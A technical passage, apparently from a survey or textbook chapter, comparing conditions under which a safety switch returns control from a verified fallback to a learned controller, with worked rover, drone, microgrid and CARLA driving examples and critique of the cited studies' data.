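If the proof fails, an engineer can retrain again or repair the network directly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each cell. The method calculates, step by step, which states the plant can reach. When it finds a cell whose action may lead to an unsafe state, it looks for another action that lets the plant stay safe. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier, so the search moves back one step. A solver then chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, and the verification resumes. All other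 cells keep their old actions, so the repair cannot cause forgetting there.

On a simulated car, the original controller completed 1,000 sampled runs without unsafe behaviour, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether these cells contained rare failures or whether the verifier was too conservative. Either is possible, because 1,000 safe runs are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%.

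They also compared repair with retraining on five cruise-control policies that must not hit the car ahead. When the methods were told only that a collision is unsafe, repair produced a proof for all five policies in about 19 seconds each and raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning for 200,000 steps produced no proofs, and every fine-tuned policy still failed in some test runs. When the methods were also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, fine-tuning did lead to a proof, but it changed the action in 97% of the cells, compared with 8% for repair.

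Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers on a version of the docking task where all six tools in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues had failed. Because the controllers were of a different kind, the result suggests that choosing a controller that is easy to verify can matter as much as the choice of tool, but it does not show that the verifier is better. Engineers must choose the controller before the initial training, because the method cannot patch an ordinary network like the rover's. The method has also worked only on plants with few state variables, and the search requires a lot of computation when a mistake occurs many steps before the collision it causes.

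## Choose the states in which control may return

A release test covers many starting states, but control returns in one particular state, when the plant is already moving and may still be close to where the policy failed. The return condition determines whether that state is good enough. It can require a fixed distance from danger, simulate what the policy would do next, allow for anything any controller could do, or track how fast a safety function is changing. A fifth option is to have no separate return decision and instead test every proposed action.

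None of these choices can make the plant unsafe as long as the switch also applies the takeover test to the first action after the return, as the safety proof requires. They differ in how long the fallback stays in control, how soon the next takeover can happen, and whether retraining affects them.

### A fixed distance from danger

The rover regains its performance controller when its smallest distance reading, l_min, satisfies

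l_min ≥ m · v_max · dt + d_safe + d_brake + ε.

With Phan and colleagues' values, the right-hand side is 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m. The first term is the distance the rover can cover in m = 5 control steps, and the last three add up to the 0.41 m takeover threshold at top speed.

Suppose control returns at 0.81 m and the policy drives straight at the obstacle at top speed. Its first five actions leave clearances of 0.73, 0.65, 0.57, 0.49 and 0.41 m, and the switch accepts them all. The sixth would leave 0.33 m, so the switch refuses it. The condition therefore rules out a new takeover in the return step and the next four steps, whatever the policy does. With m = 1 the threshold would be 0.49 m, the lowest value that satisfies the proof's requirement, and each further step of protection raises the threshold by 8 cm.

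This test needs one comparison per step and no model of the policy, so retraining doesn't affect it. It is conservative because it ignores the rover's speed and direction. A stationary rover that accelerates as hard as it can covers only 0.2 m in its first five steps, so 0.61 m would give it the same protection. A rover driving away from an obstacle also has to wait until it is 0.81 m away.

The smallest reading can come from any direction, so a rover 0.2 m wide needs a clear circle 1.82 m across before control can return. The policy may drive through a corridor 1.5 m wide at top speed, because doing so requires only 1.02 m of width. But if a takeover happens in the corridor, the fallback has to drive the rover out before the policy can resume control. Waiting for open space probably contributes to the length of the rover's takeovers, which averaged 156 steps.

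Phan and colleagues report that the exact margin made little difference to the system's behaviour, but they publish no measurements of this. Their rover drove among 12 obstacles from starting points in a 10 m by 10 m area, so it was probably never far from open space. The margin would matter more in a narrow space such as a warehouse aisle.

They also give a general version of this condition, which seems to contain a misprint. It returns control if

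sup{ d(s, s′) : takeover(s′, π_θ(s′)) is true } > c,

where d measures the distance between two states and c is the required distance. The supremum is the distance to the *farthest* state in which the policy would cause a takeover. A rover 0.3 m from one obstacle would pass because of another obstacle several metres away. The nearest such state is presumably what they meant, so an engineer should use the infimum. The general version also needs a distance that combines metres, angles and speeds, and any weighting of these is a judgement. The rover's own condition avoids that problem by using clearance alone.

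### Simulating the retrained policy

On the pendulum and the artificial pancreas, the switch asks whether the policy would cause another takeover soon. While the fallback drives, the switch copies the plant's current state into a simulation. It computes the policy's action there, applies the takeover test, simulates one step with that action and repeats. Control returns if the test is false throughout:

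return(s_t) is true if takeover(s′_k, π_θ(s′_k)) is false for every k from t to t + T,

where s′_t = s_t and s′_{k+1} = f(s′_k, π_θ(s′_k)). Phan and colleagues set T to 10, which by this formula means testing eleven actions.

The simulation's result depends on what the policy would do. If the rover were 0.9 m from an obstacle and the policy would drive at it at top speed, the fixed distance would allow the return, but the seventh action in the simulation would cause a takeover. If the rover were standing 0.3 m from the obstacle and the policy would turn and drive away safely, the simulation would allow the return at once, while the fixed distance would delay it.

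The simulation doesn't cover what happens after its last step, so it can't replace a release test. For example, the partly trained pancreas policy lasted 217 steps on average before it failed, so it would probably have passed a ten-step simulation from an ordinary starting state.

It also assumes an accurate model and a policy that always gives the same action in the same state. If the plant or the policy is random, a single simulation shows only one of many possible paths. For random plants, Phan and colleagues suggest a model checker, which examines all possible paths or calculates their probabilities, but they warn that it may need too much computation.

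Finally, the policy's parameters must not change between the simulation and the return. Phan and colleagues update θ only while the fallback is in control. They don't explain why, but the simulated condition provides a good reason. If the policy is updated after the simulation, the plant receives actions from a policy that the switch has not simulated. Even the first action may differ from the tested one, which leaves the same gap in the safety proof as a random policy does. Mao and colleagues' Real-DRL updates its policy at every step, so a simulated condition would be out of date after one action.

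Phan and colleagues' formulas don't specify whether the system tests the condition or updates the parameters first. The condition at step t uses the parameters θ_t, but it also determines whether the system updates θ at step t. An engineer can resolve this by testing the current parameters first and updating them only if the test fails.

Timing can cause the same problem. In a longer version of their microgrid paper, Damare and colleagues report that retraining finished on average 0.285 ms after their return condition became true, less than a tenth of their 3.2 ms control period. Their condition doesn't involve the policy's parameters, so the late update did not invalidate it. With a simulated condition, the switch would have to discard the unfinished update or wait a step and test the new parameters.

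Their policy also ran on a separate computer, and sending it the state and receiving an action took 4.34 ms, so each action arrived one control period late. A simulation that left out this delay would test the policy under easier conditions than the real ones.

### Safe under any controller for two periods

*SOTER* assumes nothing about the policy except the range of commands it can send. Its switch runs once per period Δ. After a return, the switch cannot react until its next run, up to Δ later, and the fallback may then need up to another Δ to send its first command. Control may therefore return only in states from which no controller could cause harm within 2Δ.

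The designer chooses a safe set and, inside it, a smaller return set. The guarantee holds under four conditions:

- The switch runs every Δ. Both controllers run at least that often, and they control the same outputs.
- From any state in the safe set, the fallback keeps the plant in the safe set forever.
- From any state in the safe set, the fallback brings the plant into the return set in finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ, so that the switch notices.
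- From any state in the return set, no commands can take the plant out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The third condition is not needed for safety. It guarantees that control will eventually return, which the other kinds of return condition do not.

On the rover, with Δ = 0.1 s and the recoverable region as the safe set, the fourth condition requires a distance of at least 0.41 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.57 m from the obstacle at top speed. A stationary rover could reach 0.32 m/s in two steps, travelling 0.032 m, and would need another 0.032 m to brake, so it must be at least 0.21 + 0.032 + 0.032 ≈ 0.27 m away. A fallback that only brakes would violate the third condition. In the earlier example it stopped the rover 0.25 m from the obstacle, which is less than 0.27 m, so control would never return.

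Because the return set allows for every possible command, engineers can retrain the policy without recalculating the set. However, a policy that issues safe commands regains control no sooner than one that issues unsafe commands. A larger Δ delays the return further because it moves both switching boundaries away from the obstacles.

*SOTER* presents the fourth condition as a protection against switching straight back, but the protection lasts for only one period. At the next run of the switch, the plant may be in a state from which it could leave the safe set within the following 2Δ. In the drone experiments, the return set was the largest that the fourth condition allows. It consisted of exactly the states in which the takeover test is false, so takeover and return shared one boundary.

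The drone patrolled a simulated city with known, stationary obstacles and no wind. Its performance controller was part of PX4, an open-source autopilot, and sometimes overshot and hit obstacles. On one course, that controller needed 10 seconds, the fallback 24, and the combined system 14. Returning control thus saved 10 of the 14 seconds that flying on the fallback alone would have added.

A longer test covered 104 hours of simulated flight and about 1,500 km. The performance controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time, and a fallback prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the switch had triggered the fallback, but the operating system did not run it in time, which violated the timing assumption in the first condition. The paper suggests that a real-time operating system would prevent this. Such delays matter especially for returning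 control, because a system that does so repeatedly depends on the fallback taking over on time each time it is needed. *SOTER* also ran on real drones, but the paper gives no separate figures for those flights.

The same drone had a second switch for its battery. Its fallback landed the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and control returned only above 85% charge. Landing doesn't charge a battery, so the third condition holds only if the drone is recharged on the ground. An engineer who writes a return condition should check that the fallback can meet it.

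Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, moved the framework to a widely used robot operating system and gave one switch three monitors, for collisions, the edge of the permitted area and battery charge. If several monitors report danger at once, a fixed priority order determines which fallback acts. Control therefore does not always return when one danger ends, because a robot that has avoided a collision may still have to charge. The monitors check the next few waypoints of the planned route instead of everything a controller could do. In a simulation, checking two waypoints ahead instead of one kept a drone farther from the walls.

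### Conditions from a barrier certificate

Calculating every state that a plant could reach takes time. Damare and colleagues avoid this in their microgrids by obtaining a *barrier certificate* before deployment. This is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. If h is positive, a proof guarantees that the fallback can keep the plant safe from there. For their largest microgrid, h is a polynomial with 92 terms, which the switch can evaluate quickly.

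Control returns when two conditions hold:

- h(s) ≥ m · η · |ḣ(s)|, where η is the control period and ḣ is the rate at which h changes. If h kept falling at its present rate, it would take at least m steps to reach zero.
- Every state variable is at least m steps away from its permitted limits, even if it changes as fast as it can. This is a fixed margin like the rover's, applied to each variable.

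The accompanying text calls this a disjunction, which would mean that one of the two is enough, but the formula requires both.

Damare and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, since h may start to fall faster. The formula also does not specify which action to assume when calculating ḣ. This matters for the rover, where a suitable function is h = clearance − 0.21 − v²/3.2, the clearance left over after braking. When the rover brakes while heading straight for an obstacle, it loses clearance as fast as its braking distance shrinks, so h stays constant and ḣ is zero. If the switch used the fallback's action to calculate ḣ, the first condition would hold during an emergency stop, and only the second could prevent a return.

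The absolute value has the opposite effect. If h is rising quickly because the plant is moving to safety, |ḣ| is large, which delays the return.

Replacing |ḣ(s)| with the fastest change possible anywhere in the permitted region would give a guarantee. Damare and colleagues decided against this because the fallback might then stay in charge longer than they wanted. They argue that a heuristic is acceptable because the return condition does not affect safety. But their switch does not apply the takeover test in the return step, and the heuristic does not guarantee that the first action after control returns is recoverable. The return step should therefore include the takeover test.

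The microgrid's switch had to keep the voltage from a set of solar panels within 3% of 480 volts. The certified region was not overly cautious. When a dummy controller kept raising the voltage, the fallback took over about three steps before the limit, on average. The trained policy was good enough that it caused no takeovers in 100 ordinary runs, so Damare and colleagues searched 100,000 starting states for disturbances that would make it fail. They found between five and eight such states for each of three configurations. From every one of them, the fallback took over and control later returned:

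| m | Average steps until return: solar only | Solar and diesel | Solar, diesel and battery | Did the retrained policy still fail from some of these states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | 14 | No |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 19 | No |

These figures come from the longer version of the paper. The conference version gives 13 and 18 steps for the last two entries of the battery column, but the published totals of 70 and 95 steps over five states match averages of 14 and 19.

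The fallback controlled the plant for less than a tenth of a second even with m = 4. Raising m by one added four to six steps in most cases, because the fallback had to bring the plant further inside the region. The extra steps gave the policy more updates, since it retrained only during takeovers. In the battery configuration, the policy received about 40 updates in total with m = 2 and 70 with m = 3, which probably explains why it stopped failing. This is weak evidence for a stricter return condition, because the test used the same few states as the retraining and an engineer can retrain a copy of the policy for longer without keeping the plant on the fallback.

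### Testing every action afresh

With the switch designed by Maderbacher and colleagues, both controllers propose an action in every control cycle. The switch computes all states that the plant could reach by the end of the cycle with the performance controller's action. If they all lie in the recoverable region, the plant carries out that action, and otherwise it carries out the fallback's. The switch does not record which controller was in charge, so control returns as soon as one of the performance controller's proposals passes this check.

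This design satisfies the proof's requirement because the switch tests every action before the plant carries it out. It also lets the policy act as often as safety permits. It still works after retraining, because the switch tests the action that the current parameters produce.

Model predictive shielding simulates the proposed action and then the fallback, and accepts the action if the fallback still reaches a state known to be safe. This avoids calculating the whole recoverable region in advance. Recovery RL instead uses a neural network to estimate the risk that an action will lead to a violation later. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a second learned policy, trained to reduce that risk, takes over. Because both the fallback and the test are learned, Recovery RL has no proof of safety. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex also allows a learned fallback, but keeps the guarantee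 by checking a complete plan at every step.

The weakness of all these methods is that a single acceptable action is poor evidence that the policy is ready to drive. Take the rover that stopped 0.25 m from an obstacle, give it a fallback that only brakes, and let the policy propose full acceleration towards the obstacle in every step:

| Step | Clearance before the step | Proposed action | What the rover does | Clearance after the step |
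|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 m | Accepted | Accelerates to 0.16 m/s | 0.242 m |
| 2 | 0.242 m | Refused | Brakes to a stop | 0.234 m |
| 3 | 0.234 m | Accepted | Accelerates to 0.16 m/s | 0.226 m |
| 4 | 0.226 m | Refused | Brakes to a stop | 0.218 m |
| 5 and later | 0.218 m | Refused | Stands still | 0.218 m |

The rover stays safe, but it changes controllers four times in half a second and ends up stuck. A fallback that turned the rover around would need several uninterrupted steps, but the switch might interrupt it as soon as the policy proposed a harmless action. Testing each action separately therefore suits fallbacks that can help in a single step, or systems in which the designer also limits how often control may change.

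### When the recoverable region is too small

All the conditions except a learned risk estimate depend on a certified region, which is usually smaller than the true one. If a verification tool could certify the rover at top speed only from 0.50 m instead of 0.41 m, takeovers would come 9 cm earlier. With the same five-step margin, control would return at 0.90 m, so the rover would need a clear circle 2 m across instead of 1.82 m. A certified region that is too small therefore causes more takeovers and makes each one longer.

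Maderbacher and colleagues explain why such regions are hard to avoid. For plants that combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, no algorithm can determine the reachable states exactly in every case. Tools therefore enclose these states in simple shapes that are too large, or in more complicated shapes that make the final check difficult. The certified region also covers only the states that the tool found to be reachable from the given starting states.

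Their system therefore enlarges the region at run time, starting from the actions the switch refuses. It first extends the states those actions would lead to slightly in every direction, so that a proof also covers similar cases. It then calculates, one control cycle at a time, where the fallback would take the plant from there. If the plant might reach an unsafe state, the system leaves the region unchanged. If every path leads back into the region, or into states the calculation has already covered, the system adds all these states to the region. If neither happens within a set number of cycles, the system treats the states as unsafe.

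A small example has one variable x, which must stay between −3 and 8. The plant is always either raising or lowering x. The fallback lowers x when it is between 0 and 5, raises it when it is between −5 and 0, and otherwise leaves its direction unchanged. Given starting values between 0 and 1, the tool certifies the region from −1 to 2. The performance controller's objective is to make x as high as possible.

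At x = 2, the learned policy proposes to go up, which would bring the plant to 4. That is outside the region, but the fallback would send the plant back down from there, so the calculation succeeds and the region grows to 4. The next proposal would bring the plant to 6. From there, the fallback would let the plant continue up past 8, so the region cannot grow further.

The first version of this work, from 2023, stopped at this point. The 2025 version adds patches for the fallback. Here the system finds the patch "down, down", which takes the plant from 6 to 4. The system verifies the patch and adds it to the fallback, which extends the region to 6. A second patch extends the region to the safety limit of 8.

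This calculation may take longer than a control cycle. If it does, Maderbacher and colleagues let the fallback take over while the proof finishes in the background. The return condition may therefore become true because the region has grown, even if the plant has barely moved. Real-time reachability, an earlier method, also enlarges the usable region, but it repeats its calculation in every period. Maderbacher and colleagues' method needs fewer new proofs as the region adapts to the policy, though retraining the policy may take the plant into new states and require more.

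Enlarging the region also affects retraining, because the replay buffer may still contain penalties for actions that the switch previously blocked but now allows. The system should recalculate these rewards or delete the samples. Otherwise, the policy will keep avoiding states that it is now allowed to use.

Jäger and colleagues' 2026 method assembles its region from parts certified in advance, so it needs no proofs at run time. This suits small computers with strict deadlines, but the region cannot grow to follow the policy.

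### Comparing the five conditions

The following table applies each condition to the rover. In the first column of distances, the rover is at rest and the policy would accelerate towards the obstacle as hard as it can. In the second, the rover is heading for the obstacle at top speed and the policy would hold that speed. The distances are calculated from Phan and colleagues' parameters, not measured. Those for the barrier certificate are based on the function h given above, the policy's own action, and a minimum clearance of 0.2 m as the only permitted limit.

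The simulated condition is the strictest for this reckless policy, but it would return control to a stationary rover at 0.21 m if the policy kept the rover there. Engineers can also combine conditions. For example, requiring both a fixed distance and a successful simulation protects against a policy that is about to fail and against small errors in the simulation, but it delays the return of control.

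| Return condition | Clearance needed at rest | Clearance needed at top speed | Effect of retraining | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance (m = 5) | 0.81 m | 0.81 m | None | Distance to danger is easy to measure and the plant has room to move away |
| Simulated policy (T = 10) | 1.09 m | 1.29 m | The switch must simulate the new parameters, which must then stay fixed until the return | The model is accurate and the policy is not random |
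| Any controller for two periods | 0.27 m | 0.57 m | None | The policy is unpredictable, and engineers can calculate what the plant could reach |
| Barrier certificate (m = 4) | 0.52 m | 0.73 m | None | A certificate exists and the switch has little computing time |
| Fresh test of every action | 0.23 m | 0.49 m | None, because the switch tests the actual action | The fallback can help in a single step and frequent switching does no harm |

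## Decide on return when weather, traffic or sensors may change

The return conditions compared so far depend on the plant's position and motion and on what a controller might do next. These are not enough when something outside the controller caused the takeover. Suppose low sun dazzles a car's front camera, and a fallback that steers by other sensors takes over. On an empty road, a rule that returns control once the car is a fixed distance from danger would do so immediately, while the camera is still dazzled. Simulating the policy would lead to the same mistake unless the simulation included the glare. If trees then shade the camera, returning control is safe only while the shade lasts.

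In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) base the decision to return control on a forecast. Their switch simulates how the weather, traffic and sensors may change over the next stretch of road, and compares the likely results of returning control with those of waiting.

### Passing and lasting faults

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes permanent faults from intermittent ones. If a fault will pass without repair, as glare does, the fallback can wait. Waiting won't fix a permanent fault such as a broken camera, so the switch has to decide whether the policy can still drive well enough without the camera.

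Permanent and passing faults may produce the same image at the moment of takeover, but they usually last for different lengths of time and have different causes, so Luo and colleagues give their switch a statistical model of each. Permanent failures follow a Weibull distribution, a standard description of how long parts survive. Passing faults become more likely in stronger sun or heavier rain, though sun and rain are unlikely to block the camera in a tunnel.

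### What monitors can and cannot show

The switch relies on monitors to detect faults. One of Luo and colleagues' monitors detects connected patches of black pixels and reports a blocked camera if they cover more than 10% of the image. On validation images, it reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed blockages and false alarms, of 98%. A monitor built this way is not designed to detect glare that turns the image white. It also cannot distinguish mud that the rain will wash off from a broken lens.

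A second monitor checks for unfamiliar camera images. A neural network compresses and reconstructs each image, with larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The monitor compares each error with those on familiar images and raises an alarm when large errors persist.

However, an unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but may have too few examples in the training data. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did cover, and a monitor that only compares images with the training data would not detect this failure.

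*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises two popular kinds of monitor, which measure how uncertain a network is or how far its internal features lie from those of the training data. Neither quantity is the same as unfamiliarity, and the paper argues that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) proposes monitoring the safety property itself, because a change in conditions does not always cause a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts failure from a run of unfamiliar observations together with uncertain actions, since a single odd image rarely ruins a task.

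Return, unlike takeover, relies on the absence of an alarm, so a monitor that misses a fault may hand the car back to a policy that lacks usable sensor data. A false alarm only reduces performance, yet designers often calibrate monitors to limit false alarms. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that such a calibration can achieve this on successful runs without guaranteeing that the monitor detects failures. It also warns that raising the alarm threshold to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

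*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a power network in which a fallback takes control whenever the learned policy's uncertainty reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers collect states in which the learned policy does worse than a reference policy, and measure the learned policy's uncertainty in each. If they accept missing 5% of these states, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the measurements, so the fallback handles the other 95%. This share holds for the calibration data, but a new kind of fault may produce different uncertainties. The learned policy regains control as soon as its uncertainty drops below the threshold, with no forecast of whether it will stay there.

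### Takeover in one step, return by search

In Dynamic Simplex, the switch makes a new decision whenever the car reaches a different kind of road, the weather or traffic changes, a component fails, or a monitor starts or stops an alarm. It scores a choice of controller a in state s by

R(s, a) = α₁ · speed − α₂ · risk − α₃ · cost.

Here speed is the controller's normalised average speed in such conditions, and risk is its likelihood of a collision. A neural network estimates both after training on 111,800 short simulations with each controller (164 hours of driving). The cost term discourages frequent switching. Luo and colleagues chose the weights α₁ = 1, α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0.5 by hand.

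For takeover, the switch leaves out the penalty on switching, which must not delay an escape from danger. It computes R for both controllers over the next step and gives control to the fallback unless the performance controller's R is higher.

For return, the cost is 0 if the system has switched at most once, and otherwise the number of switches so far divided by the largest number that fits into the planning horizon. The first return is therefore free. The switch then uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones:

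1. Starting from the present state, the search chooses a controller at each event. It prefers choices with a high average result so far and choices it has rarely tried.
2. Statistical models sample what happens next, such as rain, denser traffic or a blocked camera.
3. When the search reaches a state it has not visited before, it estimates the rest of the future by choosing at random between switching and staying.
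4. It adds up the rewards until the car has covered the next three road segments, multiplying by 0.9 for each further step, and updates the averages.

After 500 such futures, the switch takes the option with the best expected total.

Suppose the performance controller scores 0.50 in the shade and 0.20 in glare, while the fallback always scores 0.35. Returning control in the shade then gains 0.15 per road segment. If the car has already switched three times and at most six switches fit into the horizon, the penalty for returning is 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.25. This is more than the gain from one shaded segment but less than the gain from three in a row, which is 0.15 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.41 with a discount factor of 0.9. A rule that considers only the next segment would return control in both cases if it ignored the penalty, and in neither if it included it.

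Takeover can happen anywhere, but the switch blocks return at intersections, during lane changes and in roundabouts, even when the search favours return. It allows return on main roads, overpasses and freeways.

### Why return can wait for the calculation

The search took 0.94 seconds on average on a powerful desktop computer. A car at 50 km/h covers 13 metres in that time. A takeover delayed that long could cause a collision, but a delayed return only means that the fallback drives 13 metres further. Jäger and colleagues' takeover test takes a few milliseconds at most.

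A longer search led to fewer switches, with the average falling from 6.25 with 100 sampled futures per decision to 3.33 with 2,000. The search took 0.38 seconds with 100 futures and 3 seconds with 2,000, but the average safety score was slightly lower with 100. Travel time showed no such trend. It was 197 seconds with 500 futures and between 231 and 235 seconds with 100, 1,000 or 2,000, so the advantage of 500 may be chance.

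If a new event occurs during the search, the switch restarts the search from the new state. An alarm that repeatedly turns on and off before the search can finish could therefore delay the return for a long time.

The argument for a slow return also assumes that the fallback is ready when needed and safe for as long as it drives. To save computing power, Luo and colleagues run only one controller at a time. When the switch selects a controller, it runs in shadow mode until it has caught up with the car's state, and only then takes control. This warm-up is harmless before a return, but the fallback also goes through it, which would delay the takeover. Luo and colleagues do not say how long the warm-up takes.

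### The driving study

Luo and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The performance controller was Learning by Cheating, a neural network that drives using three forward-facing cameras, and the fallback was CARLA's autopilot. They created ten tracks and published results for four: a busy city centre (Track 1), a quiet suburb (Track 2), a long freeway (Track 3), and a tunnel leading into a city (Track 4).

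They compared each controller alone with three switching systems. One never returned control, one used the one-step comparison for return as well as takeover, and one planned the return by search. Each drove every track 30 times, starting in random weather. In a second experiment, the centre camera went black at a random moment and stayed black. In a third, sun or rain could block the camera temporarily.

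The following table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which the car did not complete the track:

| Camera fault | Track | Performance controller alone | Fallback alone | Never returns | One-step return | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
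| Lasting | 2 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Lasting | 3 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Lasting | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Passing | 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 11 | 3 |
| Passing | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Passing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Track 2 shows the risk of a one-way takeover. The autopilot never completed the track, so neither did the system that switched to the autopilot and never switched back. On Track 1, it was the neural network that failed every time. Only the two systems that could return control handled both tracks.

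The evidence for planning comes from the runs with camera faults. Without faults, the one-step rule failed in 3 of 120 runs and planned return in 1, a difference too small to mean anything. With lasting faults, the one-step rule failed in 33 runs and planned return in 6. With passing faults, the counts were 21 and 3. Planning did not help with a lasting fault on Track 2, where the neural network alone failed in 5 runs and planned return in 6, probably because the only alternative to the network was a fallback that could not finish the track.

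The next table shows median travel times and the average number of returns per run:

| Camera fault | Track | Never returns | One-step return | Planned return | Returns, one-step | Returns, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| None | 2 | – | 108 s | 111 s | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| None | 3 | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| None | 4 | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s | 2.4 | 1.5 |
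| Lasting | 1 | 163 s | 161 s | 158 s | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Lasting | 2 | – | 115 s | 118 s | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Lasting | 3 | 514 s | 433 s | 492 s | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Lasting | 4 | omitted | omitted | omitted | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Passing | 1 | 166 s | 109 s | 160 s | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Passing | 2 | – | 111 s | 113 s | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Passing | 3 | 514 s | 394 s | 471 s | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Passing | 4 | omitted | omitted | omitted | 2.2 | 3.3 |

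The table omits the Track 4 times with faults because each system's published median is the same in all three experiments, which looks like a copying error. A dash means no run finished. The medians seem to cover only completed runs, so the one-step rule's short times with faults exclude its failed runs.

On the three tracks where both methods finished without faults, planned return was 27% to 39% faster than never returning. With a lasting fault, the gain on Tracks 1 and 3 shrank to 3% or 4%. The smaller gain is plausible because a policy with a broken camera is seldom worth returning to.

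Compared with the one-step rule, planning halved the number of returns on some tracks when there were no faults, but increased it on Tracks 2 and 4 with lasting faults and on all four tracks with passing faults. Failed runs end early and leave less time for switching, which may explain the results for Track 2 but cannot explain those for Track 4, where neither system failed.

Luo and colleagues also computed an infraction score, where 1 is best. Half the score depends on the share of the route completed, a quarter on not hitting a vehicle, and a quarter on not hitting anything else. Planned return had a median of 1 on every track in every experiment. The one-step rule's median fell to 0.70, 0.86 and 0.75 on Tracks 1 to 3 with lasting faults, and to 0.75 on Track 1 with passing ones. The median can miss many failures. Planned return failed in a fifth of its runs on Track 2 with a lasting fault,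 yet its median there was still 1. The score is also a crude measure of safety, since a car that never sets off gets 0.5, the same as one that finishes after hitting both a vehicle and a wall.

### How much of this is due to planning?

Unlike planned return, the one-step rule neither looked ahead nor penalized switching. In the search's model, the choice of controller affects the future only through the car's speed and the count of switches, not through the weather, traffic or sensors. Without a switching penalty, looking ahead should therefore change few decisions. When Luo and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero, the planner had its best travel performance but a worse infraction score. The penalty may account for much of the improvement, and running the planner without it on the tracks with camera faults would show how much.

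The comparison with never returning doesn't isolate the effect of returning, because the never-returning system used a different takeover rule. That rule relied on the controllers' past performance and was probably more cautious. On Track 2 without faults, planned return averaged 0.7 returns per run, so at least 9 of its 30 runs had none, yet all 30 finished. With the same takeover rule, some of the never-returning system's runs should have finished too. Its median time on Track 1 also fell from 251 to 163 seconds when the camera broke, which is hard to explain.

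Luo and colleagues tested the ban on returning control at intersections and similar places, but only without camera faults. Lifting the ban made little difference on three tracks. On the freeway, the planner's failures rose from 0 to 4 of 30, possibly because the cars changed controllers at higher speeds, but four failures are too few to be sure.

The larger doubt is whether the results would carry over to a real car. The neural network learned to estimate risk on the same 50 road segments that made up the tracks, so the study does not test unfamiliar roads. The autopilot received the positions of traffic signs from the simulator, and a blocked centre camera did not affect it, whereas fog or low sun could impair both controllers of a real car at once. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks researchers to report which sensors a safeguard depends on and its maximum delay, partly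 because an alarm is useless without a working backup.

The weights are also a concern. If both scores run from 0 to 1, equal weights mean that the switch accepts a collision likelihood 10 percentage points higher in exchange for a speed gain of a tenth of the range, which few safety engineers would agree to. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify their approach. Given enough time, the search finds the best action, but only according to its model. They recommend adding a verified takeover rule, but their experiments did not include one. Their return condition was therefore not backed by a proven takeover test, unlike Phan and colleagues', and the decisions to take over and to return both relied on the same learned estimate of risk.

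### Returning after the environment has changed

Luo (2024), in *Adaptive Decision-Making in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, points out that Dynamic Simplex assumes a safe policy is always available and updates its model of the environment separately from its decisions. The system in *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does neither. When the environment changes, it plans cautiously until it has explored the new conditions enough. It then returns to ordinary planning if the environment proves predictable, and stays cautious if much of what happens is random. But because it has no separate fallback, safety depends on the cautious planner, which works from incomplete knowledge.

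The closest test on a real robot uses a simpler method. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) retrained camera-based navigation policies so that unfamiliar images produce unusual internal values. When these values exceed a calibrated limit, a recovery routine takes over. A heat map shows which part of the image caused the alarm, and the robot turns away from it or retraces its last movements. The learned policy resumes control when the alarm stops. If the alarm persists after a set number of recovery attempts, the robot halts and calls for help.

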